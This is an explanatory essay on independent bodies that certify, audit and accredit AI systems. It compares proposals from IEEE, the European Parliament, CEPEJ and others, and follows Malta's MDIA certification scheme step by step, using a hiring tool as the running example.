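# Independent bodies for certifying AI systems: remit, membership and relation to audit

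## What certification, accreditation, conformity assessment and audit mean

An independent body for certifying AI systems is an organisation separate from the companies that develop or use AI. It may examine AI systems, certify those that meet stated requirements, hear complaints from people the systems affect, or do several of these. Engineers, trade unions, parliaments and researchers have proposed such bodies since the 2010s. The proposals take most of their vocabulary from product testing and accountancy, where the terms have fairly settled meanings. Writers on AI use the terms more loosely, so two authors who both call for "third-party audits" may want quite different things.

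### The information problem

The developer of software that ranks job applicants knows which data went into it and how much it was tested before sale. The employer who buys it sees only a list of scores, and an applicant gets a rejection or hears nothing.

In January 2026 a group of American job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. They allege that the company gathers data from social media profiles and other online sources and compiles "hidden" reports, which applicants had no opportunity to correct (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The plaintiffs compare Eightfold to a credit agency, which they argue has to explain why it lowered someone's score (Fortune, 2026). According to a case note by the law firm Akin Gump, the complaint also alleges that the software labelled people "team player"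 or "introvert" before any human read their applications (*AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). These are only allegations, but they describe a problem that certification is meant to reduce, which is that the people with the most at stake know little about how they are assessed.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, describe the gap as an information asymmetry between insiders and outsiders, and they distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. A "credence" attribute, such as bias, becomes apparent only over many observations. A single rejected applicant cannot tell bias from bad luck, though someone with the records of ten thousand applications perhaps could. Outsiders can never observe a "Potemkin" attribute, such as whether the developer tested the tool rigorously before release, however much they use the product.

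People could ask the developer, who does know, but the developer also has a product to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, describes commercial pressure on companies' own safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. That incentive is not specific to large models. The employer is not neutral either, since evidence of bias in a tool it has already used could expose it to legal claims.

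Publishing more would help up to a point, but Brundage and colleagues argue that some details should stay confidential and others mean little without expert interpretation, so the public needs someone who can examine the private material and report a reliable conclusion. This is the basic case for an outside assessor, and it depends on the assessor having access to that material. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that firms already selling AI assessments see lack of access to information as a barrier to their work, because clients withhold material to protect trade secrets or do not realise what risks their systems pose. Even when assessors have access, building tests that reliably measure what they want to know remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*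 (2026).

### First, second and third parties

Checks are usually sorted by who carries them out. The base text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write most international technical standards.

In a first-party check, the provider examines what it provides, as when the developer of the hiring tool tests its own software. An outside consultant who tests the software on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as first party.

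In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user, like an employer that tries out the tool before buying it. ISO and IEC also include organisations that represent users, such as consumer associations, and even regulators that act to protect consumers. By the same logic, a trade union that examines workplace software for the members who must use it would be a second party, even if it had no ties to the vendor.

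A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. ISO and IEC treat independence as freedom from another's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A testing firm that no developer controls may still be less than impartial if it wants a developer to hire it again.

That possibility explains why Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, use the terms differently. They call an audit second-party whenever the auditor works under contract to the developer, as the big consulting companies do, and reserve "third-party" for people with no such contract, such as researchers, journalists, regulators, civil society groups and affected communities. The same paid auditor can therefore be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition and a second party under theirs. Their stricter definition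 has some merit, since a label that ignores payment can make an assessor that depends on its client seem more independent than it is. But the ISO/IEC definition is more useful for comparing institutions, because it treats payment as a separate question and does not rule out a body that charges fees before anyone has examined its safeguards.

### The four terms

**Conformity assessment** is the broadest of the four terms. ISO and IEC define it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and they count testing, inspection, certification and accreditation as forms of it. An engineer who checks a lift's brakes and doors against the safety rules is carrying out a conformity assessment, and so is the manufacturer who does the same before the lift leaves the factory. Whoever does the checking, the requirements must be written down beforehand, and the lift may fail to meet them.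 The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure that shows whether a "high-risk" AI system meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act, a "notified body" is an outside assessor that a member state has designated to carry out this procedure.

ISO describes **certification** as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. To certify a green building, for example, an outside organisation examines it against published criteria, so a tenant who could never inspect the insulation can rely on the certificate. Certificates can also cover people, processes and whole organisations.

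ISO and IEC call a statement made by the provider itself a declaration. Others call it "self-certification", a confusing term because no outside certifier is involved, and Cihon and colleagues note the conflict of interest in the practice. The term can also suggest more legal weight than the practice has. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment of an emotion-recognition system against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The researchers who carried it out state that the result does not replace the assessment EU law requires.

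A certificate can mislead in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues call decoupling. The holder may not meet the criteria, or the criteria may fail to advance their purpose even when the holder meets them all. For example, a hiring tool could meet a requirement to use a particular "diverse" dataset and still perform worse than it would with a newer one. Evidence from environmental management is moderately encouraging. Cihon and colleagues cite earlier studies of the ISO 14001 certificate, which found that holding it correlated with having the corresponding practices, and that those practices correlated with better environmental performance. These correlations don't show that certification caused the improvement, and some studies suggest that firms with higher revenues adopt certification more substantively because they can afford to.

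**Accreditation** is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or inspection firm is competent, impartial and consistent, given after an accreditation body has examined it. Accrediting a blood-testing laboratory, for example, shows that it can be trusted to produce right results, but does not show that any one patient's result is right. Likewise, a certifier's accreditation shows nothing about any one AI system. Accreditation is also optional in many settings. ISO advises buyers to look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The UK government reported in September 2025 that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

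**External audit** comes from accountancy, where an outside accountant checks a company's books against accounting standards and gives an opinion that investors and lenders act on. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) apply this model to AI in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They define an audit as one in which an independent auditor evaluates a system against public criteria, reaches a definite result such as pass or fail, and publishes at least part of that result. They have used the method to carry out bias audits of hiring software, which New York City requires by law. An internal audit, by contrast, is a form of self-assessment, and an impact assessment can end in an open list of risks with no verdict.

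People confuse audit and certification partly because they overlap. A certifier may audit an organisation before granting a certificate, and ISO and IEC class an audit as a way of finding out how far requirements are met, which comes before any attestation. An audit can also stand alone and end in a report, with no certificate to suspend or withdraw later.

Writers on AI use the word "audit" much more broadly. Hartmann and colleagues include journalists who probe a system from outside with little or no access, while Lam and colleagues do not count such work as an audit in the conventional sense. Brundage and colleagues require "deep, secure access" to non-public information. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners in Japan for *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* and warn that people who have not first agreed on the scope and timing of an "AI audit" tend to misunderstand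 one another.

### The tool and the people who use it

Hiring software also shows why scope matters, because an unfair rejection can start with the company that develops the software or with the employer that uses it. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of legal definitions from the AI Act, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses the system under its own authority. If we apply these European terms to the Eightfold case, Eightfold is the provider and an employer using its rankings is a deployer.

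Ema and colleagues consider a hypothetical tool that makes hiring decisions from written applications and interview recordings. An auditor of the system would want to examine the trained model, the historical personnel data behind it, and even the cameras, since a poor recording can affect the result. An auditor of the employer's human resources department would instead ask whether a member of staff makes the decision when the software cannot. If the department supplied past hiring records as training data, the auditor would also ask who decided which of those candidates counted as good, and whether a second person checked.

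A sound tool can do harm if it is used carelessly. For example, an employer might take a tool designed to rank applications for a human reader and set it to reject the bottom half automatically. Applicants would not be protected from this even if the provider had tested the tool honestly. A conscientious department can also follow every procedure and still pass on the bias of a model it cannot inspect. A certificate for the design therefore does not cover the tool's use unless its terms include both. Some companies build and use their own tools, and are responsible for both.

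An assessor may also check an organisation, examining its policies, training and approval procedures without testing any particular product. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, is of this type, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns against treating a certificate under it as proof that an individual system complies with the AI Act. Ema and colleagues expect the public to be disappointed, because people may want assurance that a system is safe and always right when the auditor could examine only the company's internal controls.

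### Three functions, and the chain around them

Proposals for an independent AI body draw on three functions. The body could assess, which means examining a system or its use and reporting the findings. It could certify, which means deciding whether the findings meet the requirements and formally attesting to that decision. Or it could hear complaints from people who believe a system has wronged them.

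One organization can assess an AI system and another can certify it. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a consulting firm that examines a corporation's AI system so that a government agency can certify it for the benefit of consumers. A person who thinks a company does not deserve its certificate can already complain to the certifier, and ISO refers most such complaints there. An applicant rejected by an AI system has a different complaint, about how the system treated her, and she may have it even if no one ever certified the system. Neither certification nor audit, as ISO and IEC define them, includes hearing that kind of complaint.

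The proposals differ, and few bodies combine all three functions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) presents the report of a working group concerned with certification. The UK government's roadmap aims for a recognised profession of AI assessors and does not cover the certification of AI products. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to have the access they need to investigate for themselves.

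Whatever its functions, a body of this kind would depend on other institutions. Somebody has to write the requirements, which involves social as well as technical choices. Ema and colleagues point out that "fairness" has two main technical measures, treating individuals alike and parity between groups such as men and women, and that developers cannot expect to satisfy both at once. An assessor has nothing definite to check until someone chooses between them. The working group at the Schwartz Reisman Institute holds that governments should settle such social objectives and standards committees should work out how to meet them. ISO writes standards but leaves checking and certification to separate certification bodies.

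National accreditation bodies then check the certifiers, and themselves submit to evaluation by their peers abroad. The German accreditation body DAkkS says that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated exists to organise these peer evaluations worldwide, so that countries can accept one another's certificates. The new organisation took over from two older international associations on 1 January 2026, according to *Global ACI*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

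The chain ends with accreditors who inspect one another and have no final authority above them. Lam and colleagues borrow the phrase "regress of mistrust" for the risk that each new layer of checking moves the demand for trust from the company to its auditor, who then needs an auditor too. Their partial answer is to publish the criteria and results so that outsiders can judge some of the work for themselves.

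## What the body would examine: the system, its use and the organisation behind it

An independent body can publish criteria only for what it has a right to examine, and supporters of such a body disagree about how far that right should extend. Six proposals from 2019 to 2024 cover most of the range, from every AI product in the world to only the software used in courtrooms.

### Six remits

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a long set of recommendations from the world's largest association of technical professionals, proposes the widest remit. It calls for an independent international body "akin to ISO" to oversee whether AI products meet ethical criteria during design, in use, and later as the products change and interact with one another. The body would also run a certification process. The recommendation does not specify the criteria, who could request an examination or what would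 follow a bad result. The obvious candidates for the criteria are the eight general principles that Tech Monitor picked out in its report on the publication. The document's views are not necessarily IEEE policy. By March 2020, IEEE had taken the more modest step of completing the first phase of its own ethics certification programme, whose criteria include transparency and accountability, according to Business Wire's *IEEE Invites Companies, Governments and Other Stakeholders Globally to Expand on Ethics* (2020).

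The European Economic and Social Committee, an assembly of employers, trade unions and other groups that advises the EU, wanted two certificates. Its opinion *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019) describes the first as a certification system based on test procedures, which would let companies state that their AI systems are reliable and safe. The second, a "trusted-AI Business Certificate", would go to companies that comply with all the rules. The opinion, which passed by 198 votes to 1, does not specify who would do the testing. According to CDE Almería's *The EESC proposes a certification for artificial intelligence products*, the committee announced that an independent body would test products for resilience, safety and the absence of bias. Industry Europe reported that companies could then use the certificate to show that their products are based on reliable AI.

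A year later the European Parliament asked for a compulsory scheme. Its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) summarises the resolution, which passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Under the law it requested, each member state would name an independent public body to assess risk, check compliance and certify. According to the committee text behind the resolution, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the national body would first decide whether a technology is high-risk, considering the sector, the specific use and the severity of the likely harm. High-risk technologies would have to undergo an assessment for a "certificate of ethical compliance", and the developer, deployer or user of any other technology could apply for the same certificate.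 The body would also carry out an assessment when someone suspected a breach. The AI Act of 2024 contains no such certificate, though it cites the resolution in a footnote (reproduced in *Recital (5)*, a page of an unofficial annotated edition).

The narrowest remit covers only courts. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ). In 2018, CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter for AI in judicial systems. In *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, a study for CEPEJ, Quiniou (2020) examined whether the commission could certify tools against the charter's five principles, which concern fundamental rights, non-discrimination, the quality and security of data, transparency, and control by the user. The tools range from search engines for case law to systems that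 predict the outcome of a dispute. CEPEJ adopted the study in December 2020.

*A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) proposes an agency that would write criteria for certifying ethical and human rights requirements and monitor the certification schemes that others run, but would not certify AI systems itself. Stahl and colleagues drafted its terms of reference in SHERPA, a research project on the ethics of AI, with the help of a stakeholder board, a focus group of five experts and ten interviews. The agency's powers would be mostly soft, such as issuing opinions, recommendations and guidance. The EU chose a lighter arrangement. The 2021 draft of the AI Act provided for an advisory European AI Board made up mainly of member states' representatives, and the final Act kept the Board and created no independent agency.

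The most recent of the six, the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), describes a market of accredited certifiers overseen by government. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum convened the group, whose members came from universities, auditing firms and technology companies. In the group's scheme, a certificate could cover an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products. The group advises governments to require certification for high-risk uses and to favour certified systems when they buy AI.

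| Proposal | What it would examine | Yardstick | Who sets an examination going | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-like world body (2019) | Products, from design to interaction with other products | Ethical criteria | Open | Open |
| EU testing body (2019) | Products, with a separate certificate for companies | Safety, resilience and absence of bias; for companies, existing rules and part of an expert checklist | The company | Voluntary |
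| National public bodies (2020) | Development, deployment and use | Law, with ethical principles written into it | The authority for high-risk AI, the applicant for the rest | Compulsory for high-risk AI |
| Certificate for court tools (2020) | Data, model, interface and results | Five principles of an ethical charter | The tool's publisher | Open, with a preference for compulsion |
| European AI agency (2022) | Other people's certification schemes | EU law, fundamental rights and ethical values | The agency, or an authority that wants advice | Advisory |
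| Market of certifiers (2024) | Organisations, staff, systems and products | Objectives that governments set | The organisation that wants the certificate | Voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires it |

### What the certificate would cover

The European Economic and Social Committee wanted a certificate for companies partly because it doubted that oversight of AI systems would be enough. It argued that nobody can explain a machine-learning system's decisions in simple terms and that developers update the systems regularly. It therefore recommended relying more on trustworthy companies and professionals than on algorithms.

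Quiniou describes a similar technical difficulty. When a system follows rules that its designer wrote, an assessor can read the decision tree and find a discriminatory criterion. A system that learns from data is harder to read and may keep changing after the assessment. He concludes that a lasting certificate can cover only a few fixed elements, such as the sources of the data or the initial learning model. This slightly overstates the problem, since many models change only when the developer releases a new version, though new versions are frequent.

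Certifying the company avoids this problem but, as with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, does not establish whether any particular product works. ISO and IEC have separate procedures for certifying management systems and products, and the Certification Working Group wants certifiers to develop joint rules. A joint certificate would confirm that the developer has a sound way of finding and treating risks and that the product does what it should in a particular setting. That seems the right aim, though it means paying for two examinations.

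A joint certificate does not necessarily cover the person who uses the product. Quiniou describes a judge whose software proposes detention and who cannot tell why. Because judges must give reasons, the judge may be tempted to decide on detention first and then construct a separate argument for it. Testing the software would not reveal this, because the fault lies in how the judge reasons after reading the output. Quiniou suggests that a state body trying out such a tool should train the judges and certify them as well as the platform, which would extend CEPEJ's certificate to people.

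These distinctions are hardest to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it, and two years later a court uses it to build a tool for finding precedents. Nobody could have examined the court's use while the company was training the model. The European Parliament's test for high risk depends on sector and specific use, so it gives no clear result for a model that has neither. Quiniou's criteria are no easier to apply. One of them requires a "hermetic separation" between services with different purposes, such as a search engine and a decision aid, and the assessor checks this by inspecting the databases behind each. But a single language model can do both jobs, depending on the question a judge types.

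The working group lists ready-made, pre-trained models among the things that established certification methods don't cover, because the people who develop them work in a different context from the people who use them. For products that contain "substantial unknowns" it would rely more on management systems and risk assessment, but it insists that the context of use still matters. In the court example, one assessor could examine what the model's developer knows at release, such as the training data, the test results and the warnings passed on to customers, and another could examine the court's tool.

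That leaves a gap between them. If the tool invents a precedent, the court may blame the model, and the model's developer may reply that nobody should have used it for legal research without a check. The working group found no agreed scheme for deciding which party must substantiate which claim. It recommends a "reference architecture" modelled on two documents that the American standards agency NIST wrote for cloud computing in 2011. Those documents set out the layers of a cloud service and who is responsible for each. Of the six remits, only IEEE's expressly includes how products behave in combination. But the right to examine every combination is of little use unless somebody can also test them, and there are a great many.

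### When the system is lawful and the use is not welcome

People distrust many legal practices, and the working group's examples are payday lending and robocalls. A credit-scoring model could be accurate, treat ethnic groups alike and comply with data protection law. A bank might use it to turn down applicants who could not repay, while a payday lender, also within the law, might use the same model to find people so short of money that they will accept almost any rate.

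A certificate for the model would be the same in both cases. A body that also examined the use, but only against the law, would pass both the bank and the lender. To tell them apart, the body would need the right to examine use and a criterion that goes beyond the law, such as a rule that lenders should not seek out customers because they are desperate.

Even with both, the body may never examine the payday lender, because certification is voluntary and a business that expects to fail has good reason not to apply. The bank would get a mark to display, which helps borrowers who can choose between the two, but the payday lender's customers often can't.

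If the certificate were compulsory, the body could reach the lender, but it would then be stopping a lawful business based on principles that no parliament had passed. Stahl and colleagues quote the lawyer Paul Nemitz, who holds that ethical rules can prepare the way for law but cannot replace it, because they lack democratic legitimacy and binding force. The European Parliament took a similar view of its own request. Its committee wrote that common ethical principles are effective only when the law also contains them and someone is responsible for checking compliance. Once a legislature has done both, a lender that violates the principles is breaking the law, so the body would no longer be stopping a lawful business.

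Whether a body should certify against legal or ethical standards therefore depends on whether certification is compulsory or voluntary. A body that can keep a product off the market needs standards set by the legislature. Stricter ethical standards should be applied only to organisations that agree to be examined against them.

Public purchasing lies somewhere between the two. The European Parliament's committee suggested that high-risk technologies might need the certificate to be eligible for public contracts, and that schools should aim to use certified systems. The working group thinks that even informal notice from a large government agency, a year or two ahead, would create demand for certification. A buyer can require more than the law does without preventing anyone from selling elsewhere. Such requirements would not affect the payday lender, who doesn't need government contracts,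 but they could matter a great deal for software that courts, schools and benefit offices use.

Whether certification is voluntary or compulsory also affects what an assessor can examine. Quiniou expects that companies with the most advanced algorithms might forgo a voluntary certificate if they had to disclose their full source code to get it. He considers access to the code feasible under a compulsory scheme, provided the body protects trade secrets. However, demanding compulsory requirements can keep new companies out of a market, and other countries might challenge them at the World Trade Organization as a barrier to trade. He considers the risk of such a challenge low for a certificate from an intergovernmental body with a human rights purpose.

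### One sector or all

A body that deals with one sector can set much more specific criteria. CEPEJ's charter concerns courts, so Quiniou could write a criterion about hiding judges' names from predictive software to stop litigants from shopping for a lenient court. No general AI standard would cover this. In 2020, the European standards organisations told the European Commission more generally that safety, fairness, privacy and security vary in importance between applications.

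Small sectors also risk being neglected. Quiniou puts the market for legal services at little more than one per cent of world economic output, and notes that technical standards committees, which are dominated by companies and include few lawyers, concentrate on areas with commercial promise. Public attitudes can also lead to neglect. In a Maltese survey, only half of the respondents were comfortable with AI in justice, against 80 per cent for transport. Malta apparently left justice out of its pilot projects for that reason, though a certificate might be most useful in the sector people worry about most.

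However, if a hospital, a court and an employer all build on the same model, three sector bodies would each examine it, perhaps with different results. Stahl and colleagues give shared expertise as a main argument for a single body, because few regulators have all the technical, legal and ethical knowledge needed to judge AI. They also report the counterarguments that a new body may duplicate the work of existing regulators, and may give false assurance if it lacks the competence to judge what it examines. They propose an agency that complements sector regulators without taking over their work.

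The European Parliament's committee tried to combine cross-sector and sectoral certification. Its national bodies would cover all sectors, but the compulsory part of the scheme would apply only to listed high-risk sectors and uses, and the bodies would have to cooperate with the authorities that already enforce sector laws. This has a practical advantage over a purely sectoral scheme, because a national body would be responsible for a general-purpose model before any sector had adopted it. A specialist certifier would probably still write better criteria for court software.

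### Whether anyone can certify an ethical principle

All six proposals involve certifying something ethical in some way. Critics say ethical principles are too vague for that. Stahl and colleagues collect the main complaints about published AI principles: powerful companies can bend them to their purposes, nobody can enforce them, and they serve as "ethics washing" to keep regulation away.

Vague principles are a bigger problem for a certifier than for someone writing guidelines, because the certifier has to grant or refuse a certificate. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a product respects human autonomy without either making a mistake. Someone must also decide which principles to use. The working group notes that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch has catalogued more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI. If each developer could choose its own, buyers could not compare certificates.

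Quiniou's study is the most thorough attempt to answer this objection by turning principles into things an assessor can check. For non-discrimination, the assessor changes one detail of a case at a time, such as the surname, home address or income, and checks whether the result changes. For the independence of judges, the assessor runs the same search from accounts with different histories to find out whether the search engine has been profiling the judges who use it. For user control, defendants must see a notice that AI is involved in their case and be able to opt out, and the assessor confirms that opting out sends the case to an ordinary court. Two assessors who followed these instructions would usually agree. Quiniou adds that "human rights by design" is more feasible than "ethics by design", because human rights law consists of articles one can cite.

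This is a good answer for part of the charter, but it is weaker where an indicator settles a disputed question without saying so. Under Quiniou's list, assessors look for the removal of data that could reveal sensitive facts about the parties. But he grants that removing such data can itself create bias, and that information about a defendant's health may reduce that person's responsibility. Whoever wrote the indicator removed the vagueness by deciding which consideration should win, and others might have decided differently.

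His indicators are also sparser where the principle is broadest. To show that a learning system takes account of fundamental rights from the outset, the publisher submits an impact assessment and, for some systems, a report explaining how the training data and methods respect those rights. If the system's workings are hard to explain, the publisher must also appoint an independent AI officer. These requirements check how the publisher did its work but do not measure the system's behaviour.

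Others would certify the process openly and from the start. The working group lists several features of AI that current measurement methods cannot handle. For now, it recommends that certifiers examine a developer's processes, impact assessments and treatment of risks, and continue to monitor the system. It points to IEC 61508, the standard for safety-critical software, under which engineers have long used structured risk assessment effectively even when they did not know in advance what might go wrong. An assessor can find out whether a company assessed the impact of its product, who read the assessment and what they changed because of it.

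The comparison with safety engineering is slightly too favourable, because everybody in a chemical plant agrees that the process should prevent explosions. The working group itself complains that early management standards for AI do not specify whether the goal is safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The payday lender could therefore pass by keeping immaculate records and reviewing its model every quarter.

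The objection therefore holds against a certificate that only calls a system "ethical". It is much weaker against one that lists what the assessor checked and names whoever chose those checks. Both replies depend on that choice, and the proposals differ on who should make it. IEEE's recommendation leaves this open, Stahl and colleagues would have an EU agency draft the criteria, and the working group leaves the objectives to governments.

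## How an assessment would run, from application to withdrawal of the certificate

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a public authority that an act of parliament created in 2018, first offered certificates for blockchain software and extended the scheme to AI in 2019. It wrote its own controls because the international standards of the time had little that was specific to AI. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as the first framework of its kind that a national authority had put into practice with legal powers behind it. Ellul chaired MDIA and McCarthy was its first chief executive, so the paper is a good guide to how the scheme was meant to work but less reliable on how well it worked.

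MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023) contains the rules of the successor scheme, which covers all kinds of software. It keeps most of the original steps and describes the later ones in more detail. To follow one case through both versions, suppose the developer of a tool that ranks job applicants wants a Maltese certificate.

### The application and the blueprint

Certification is voluntary unless a sector's authority requires it. Ellul and colleagues defend this by arguing that the activity, not the technology, should determine whether certification is compulsory. For example, American law has banned certain kinds of discrimination in credit scoring since the 1970s, whether a clerk or a program works out the score. On this view, a labour authority could require a certificate for hiring tools, while a film recommender would never need one.

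The developer first sends MDIA documents about both the company and the software. For the highest level of the 2023 scheme, the chief executive and anyone who owns a quarter or more of the company must supply a recent police conduct certificate, and the company must show that its taxes are in order. This is a lot to ask about people who may never have worked on the code, and it probably reflects the scheme's origins in blockchain, where customers had good reason to wonder who was behind a project.

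The most important document is the "blueprint", a detailed description of what the system does, how it works and how the company runs it. In the original scheme, the developer also had to name the techniques it used, explain why it wanted a certificate and describe how it managed risks such as discriminatory bias in the training data. Part of the blueprint, including the system's expected accuracy and the limits of any measures against bias, had to be in plain English for the system's direct users. For a hiring tool, those users are probably the recruiters, so the rule does not obviously help the applicants it ranks.

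MDIA also has to decide whether the product counts as AI. It used criteria rather than a fixed definition. The software's logic had to be based on underlying datasets, and the software needed at least one of four other features, such as predicting results for new inputs. The hiring tool would easily meet these criteria.

If the paperwork is in order, MDIA issues a letter of intent and the developer appoints an auditor from an approved list. The accountancy firm BDO was among the first on the list, according to The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019). MDIA later announced a fifth auditor.

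### What the auditor examines

The original scheme had 63 controls for AI, grouped under principles such as human autonomy, fairness, prevention of harm and explicability. Not every control suits every system, so a developer could leave some out if it justified each omission in the blueprint. This rule is sensible, but it lets the developer make the first decision about what the auditor will examine.

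The auditor then mainly reviews the code to check that the software does what the blueprint describes. The review also covers how the company designed and developed the system. At the second-highest level of the 2023 scheme, a technical expert interviews staff, examines evidence and can ask for more. The developer must cooperate fully.

A code review suits a blockchain contract better than a hiring tool. Ellul and colleagues explain that a learning system can behave wrongly even when its code has no bugs, because its training data was insufficient or biased. Their example is a program that identifies dog breeds but was never taught to check for a dog first, so it may assign a breed to a cat. An auditor would therefore learn little from the hiring tool's code about whether it marks down women, and would have to run the tool on many applications. Ellul and colleagues concede that such testing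 is limited by the range of cases it covers.

The scheme required three safeguards that keep working after the audit. The first is a "harness", software that monitors inputs and outputs and steps in when a result falls outside the boundaries set in the blueprint. A separate "forensic node" records inputs, outputs and any data that might help explain a decision, in real time and in a secure store. A "technical administrator" must always be available to halt the system or return it to an earlier version, so the company has to keep copies of its old models.

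How well a harness works depends on the boundaries. A harness that checks each applicant's score separately will catch a score of 140 out of 100 but miss a bias that lowers every woman's score by three points. To find that bias, someone has to compare groups across thousands of records, which the forensic node would at least hold.

The scheme has two kinds of audit. Ellul and colleagues describe the first, Type 1, as giving assurance of "functional correctness", but under the 2023 rules for the highest level the auditor gives a more limited opinion, on whether the description of the system is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor also examines whether the controls worked, normally over six months to a year. A Type 1 auditor could confirm that the hiring tool's developer has a good procedure for checking each new version for bias, but finding out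 whether staff skipped it when a release was late would require a Type 2 audit.

Both kinds follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditing things other than financial accounts. The highest Maltese level requires "reasonable assurance", the auditors' term for high but not absolute confidence.

### The decision and what the public sees

Under the 2023 rules, the auditor gives its report to the developer, who must pass it to MDIA. The contract between developer and auditor must also give MDIA the right to read the report and ask the auditor questions. MDIA, not the auditor, then decides whether to grant the certificate, grant it with conditions or refuse it. If the auditor has found a serious failing, MDIA may give the developer a month to produce a plan for fixing it.

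A developer normally has up to six months to make the repairs that MDIA sets as conditions. Since a certificate at the highest level lasts one year, a product could spend half that time certified with a known weakness. MDIA can decide whether to mention the conditions on the certificate, so a buyer might not find out about the weakness.

MDIA publishes each certificate on its website while it is valid, and the developer must link to it. The certificate states the kind of technology, the types of control the auditor examined and whether the audit was Type 1 or Type 2. An employer who knows the difference between the two types can learn a good deal from this. The auditor's report is private to the developer, but MDIA can access it.

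The year starts on the day of issue, even if the product is not yet in use. If a developer got a Type 1 certificate in January and launched the hiring tool in October, the certificate would therefore expire three months after the launch.

### Changes, renewal and withdrawal

The original scheme required a follow-up audit after every material change and renewal of the certificate every two years. The successor scheme shortened the renewal period to one year at the highest level and kept two years for the lesser "mark of credit", which follows a technical expert's review. To renew, a developer normally repeats the whole process, though MDIA may let it reuse documents that have not changed.

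Between renewals, the holder needs written approval before it replaces its chief executive or auditor, alters users' rights or makes significant changes to the software. It must report lesser changes within thirty days. MDIA can suspend the certificate while it assesses the effect of a change.

It is hard to decide which software changes are significant. MDIA defines a material change as one that requires a revision of the blueprint. The rules exempt upgrades and maintenance from prior approval, but as printed the exemption covers changes that "do materially change the functionality", which is presumably missing a "not". Even with the "not", the developer has to make the first judgement about whether a change is material. For example, if the blueprint describes a hiring model trained on a company's past decisions, retraining it on newer decisions may change who is shortlisted while the blueprint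 remains accurate.

Honest reporting therefore matters a great deal, but MDIA's *Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2022), a consultation text for the original scheme, proposed fines of at most €10,000 for making a material change without approval and €7,500 for not reporting one. A large software company would hardly notice such a fine, though it might care about losing the certificate.

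MDIA can revoke a certificate if the information behind it was false, if the holder breaks a condition or if a change makes it inappropriate. It can also withdraw one whenever new information casts doubt on the original decision. The clause on immediate revocation requires MDIA to inform the developer and the assessor, but does not mention customers. An employer who bought the hiring tool because of its certificate might learn of the withdrawal only by finding the entry gone from the website.

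### What became of the Maltese scheme

The AI programme under its original name has ended. OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists it as inactive and complete. AI developers can still apply under the successor scheme. MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, the authority's current web page, lists AI as one of four technologies the scheme can focus on and uses the word "certification" only for the highest of four levels. The three lower levels are a self-assessment, a supervised trial known as a sandbox, and the technical expert's review.

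It is unclear how many AI systems MDIA has certified. MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 counts ten active applications in the sandbox and two newly approved technical experts, but gives no total for certified AI systems. The missing total does not show that there were none, but without it people outside MDIA cannot easily judge whether developers wanted the certificate or how often MDIA refused one.

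Demand for Malta's audits seems to have come mostly from official requirements. In the two cases Ellul and colleagues mention, the financial regulator required audits of cryptocurrency businesses and the health authority required an audit of the national COVID-19 tracing app. Neither case clearly involved an AI system. Malta is therefore a good source on how to write rules for an AI certificate, but it offers little evidence on whether such a certificate works.

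MDIA is now also the main authority in Malta for enforcing the EU AI Act, with powers it could use from 2 August 2026, according to MDIA's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Act has its own compulsory procedure, which a Maltese certificate does not replace. But MDIA may now have to investigate a product it certified, and a finding against the product would also reflect badly on its decision to certify it.

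### What a certificate tells a buyer

An employer choosing a hiring tool wants to know how likely a certified tool is to be sound. That depends on how often sound systems pass, how often faulty ones fail, and what share of the systems submitted were sound.

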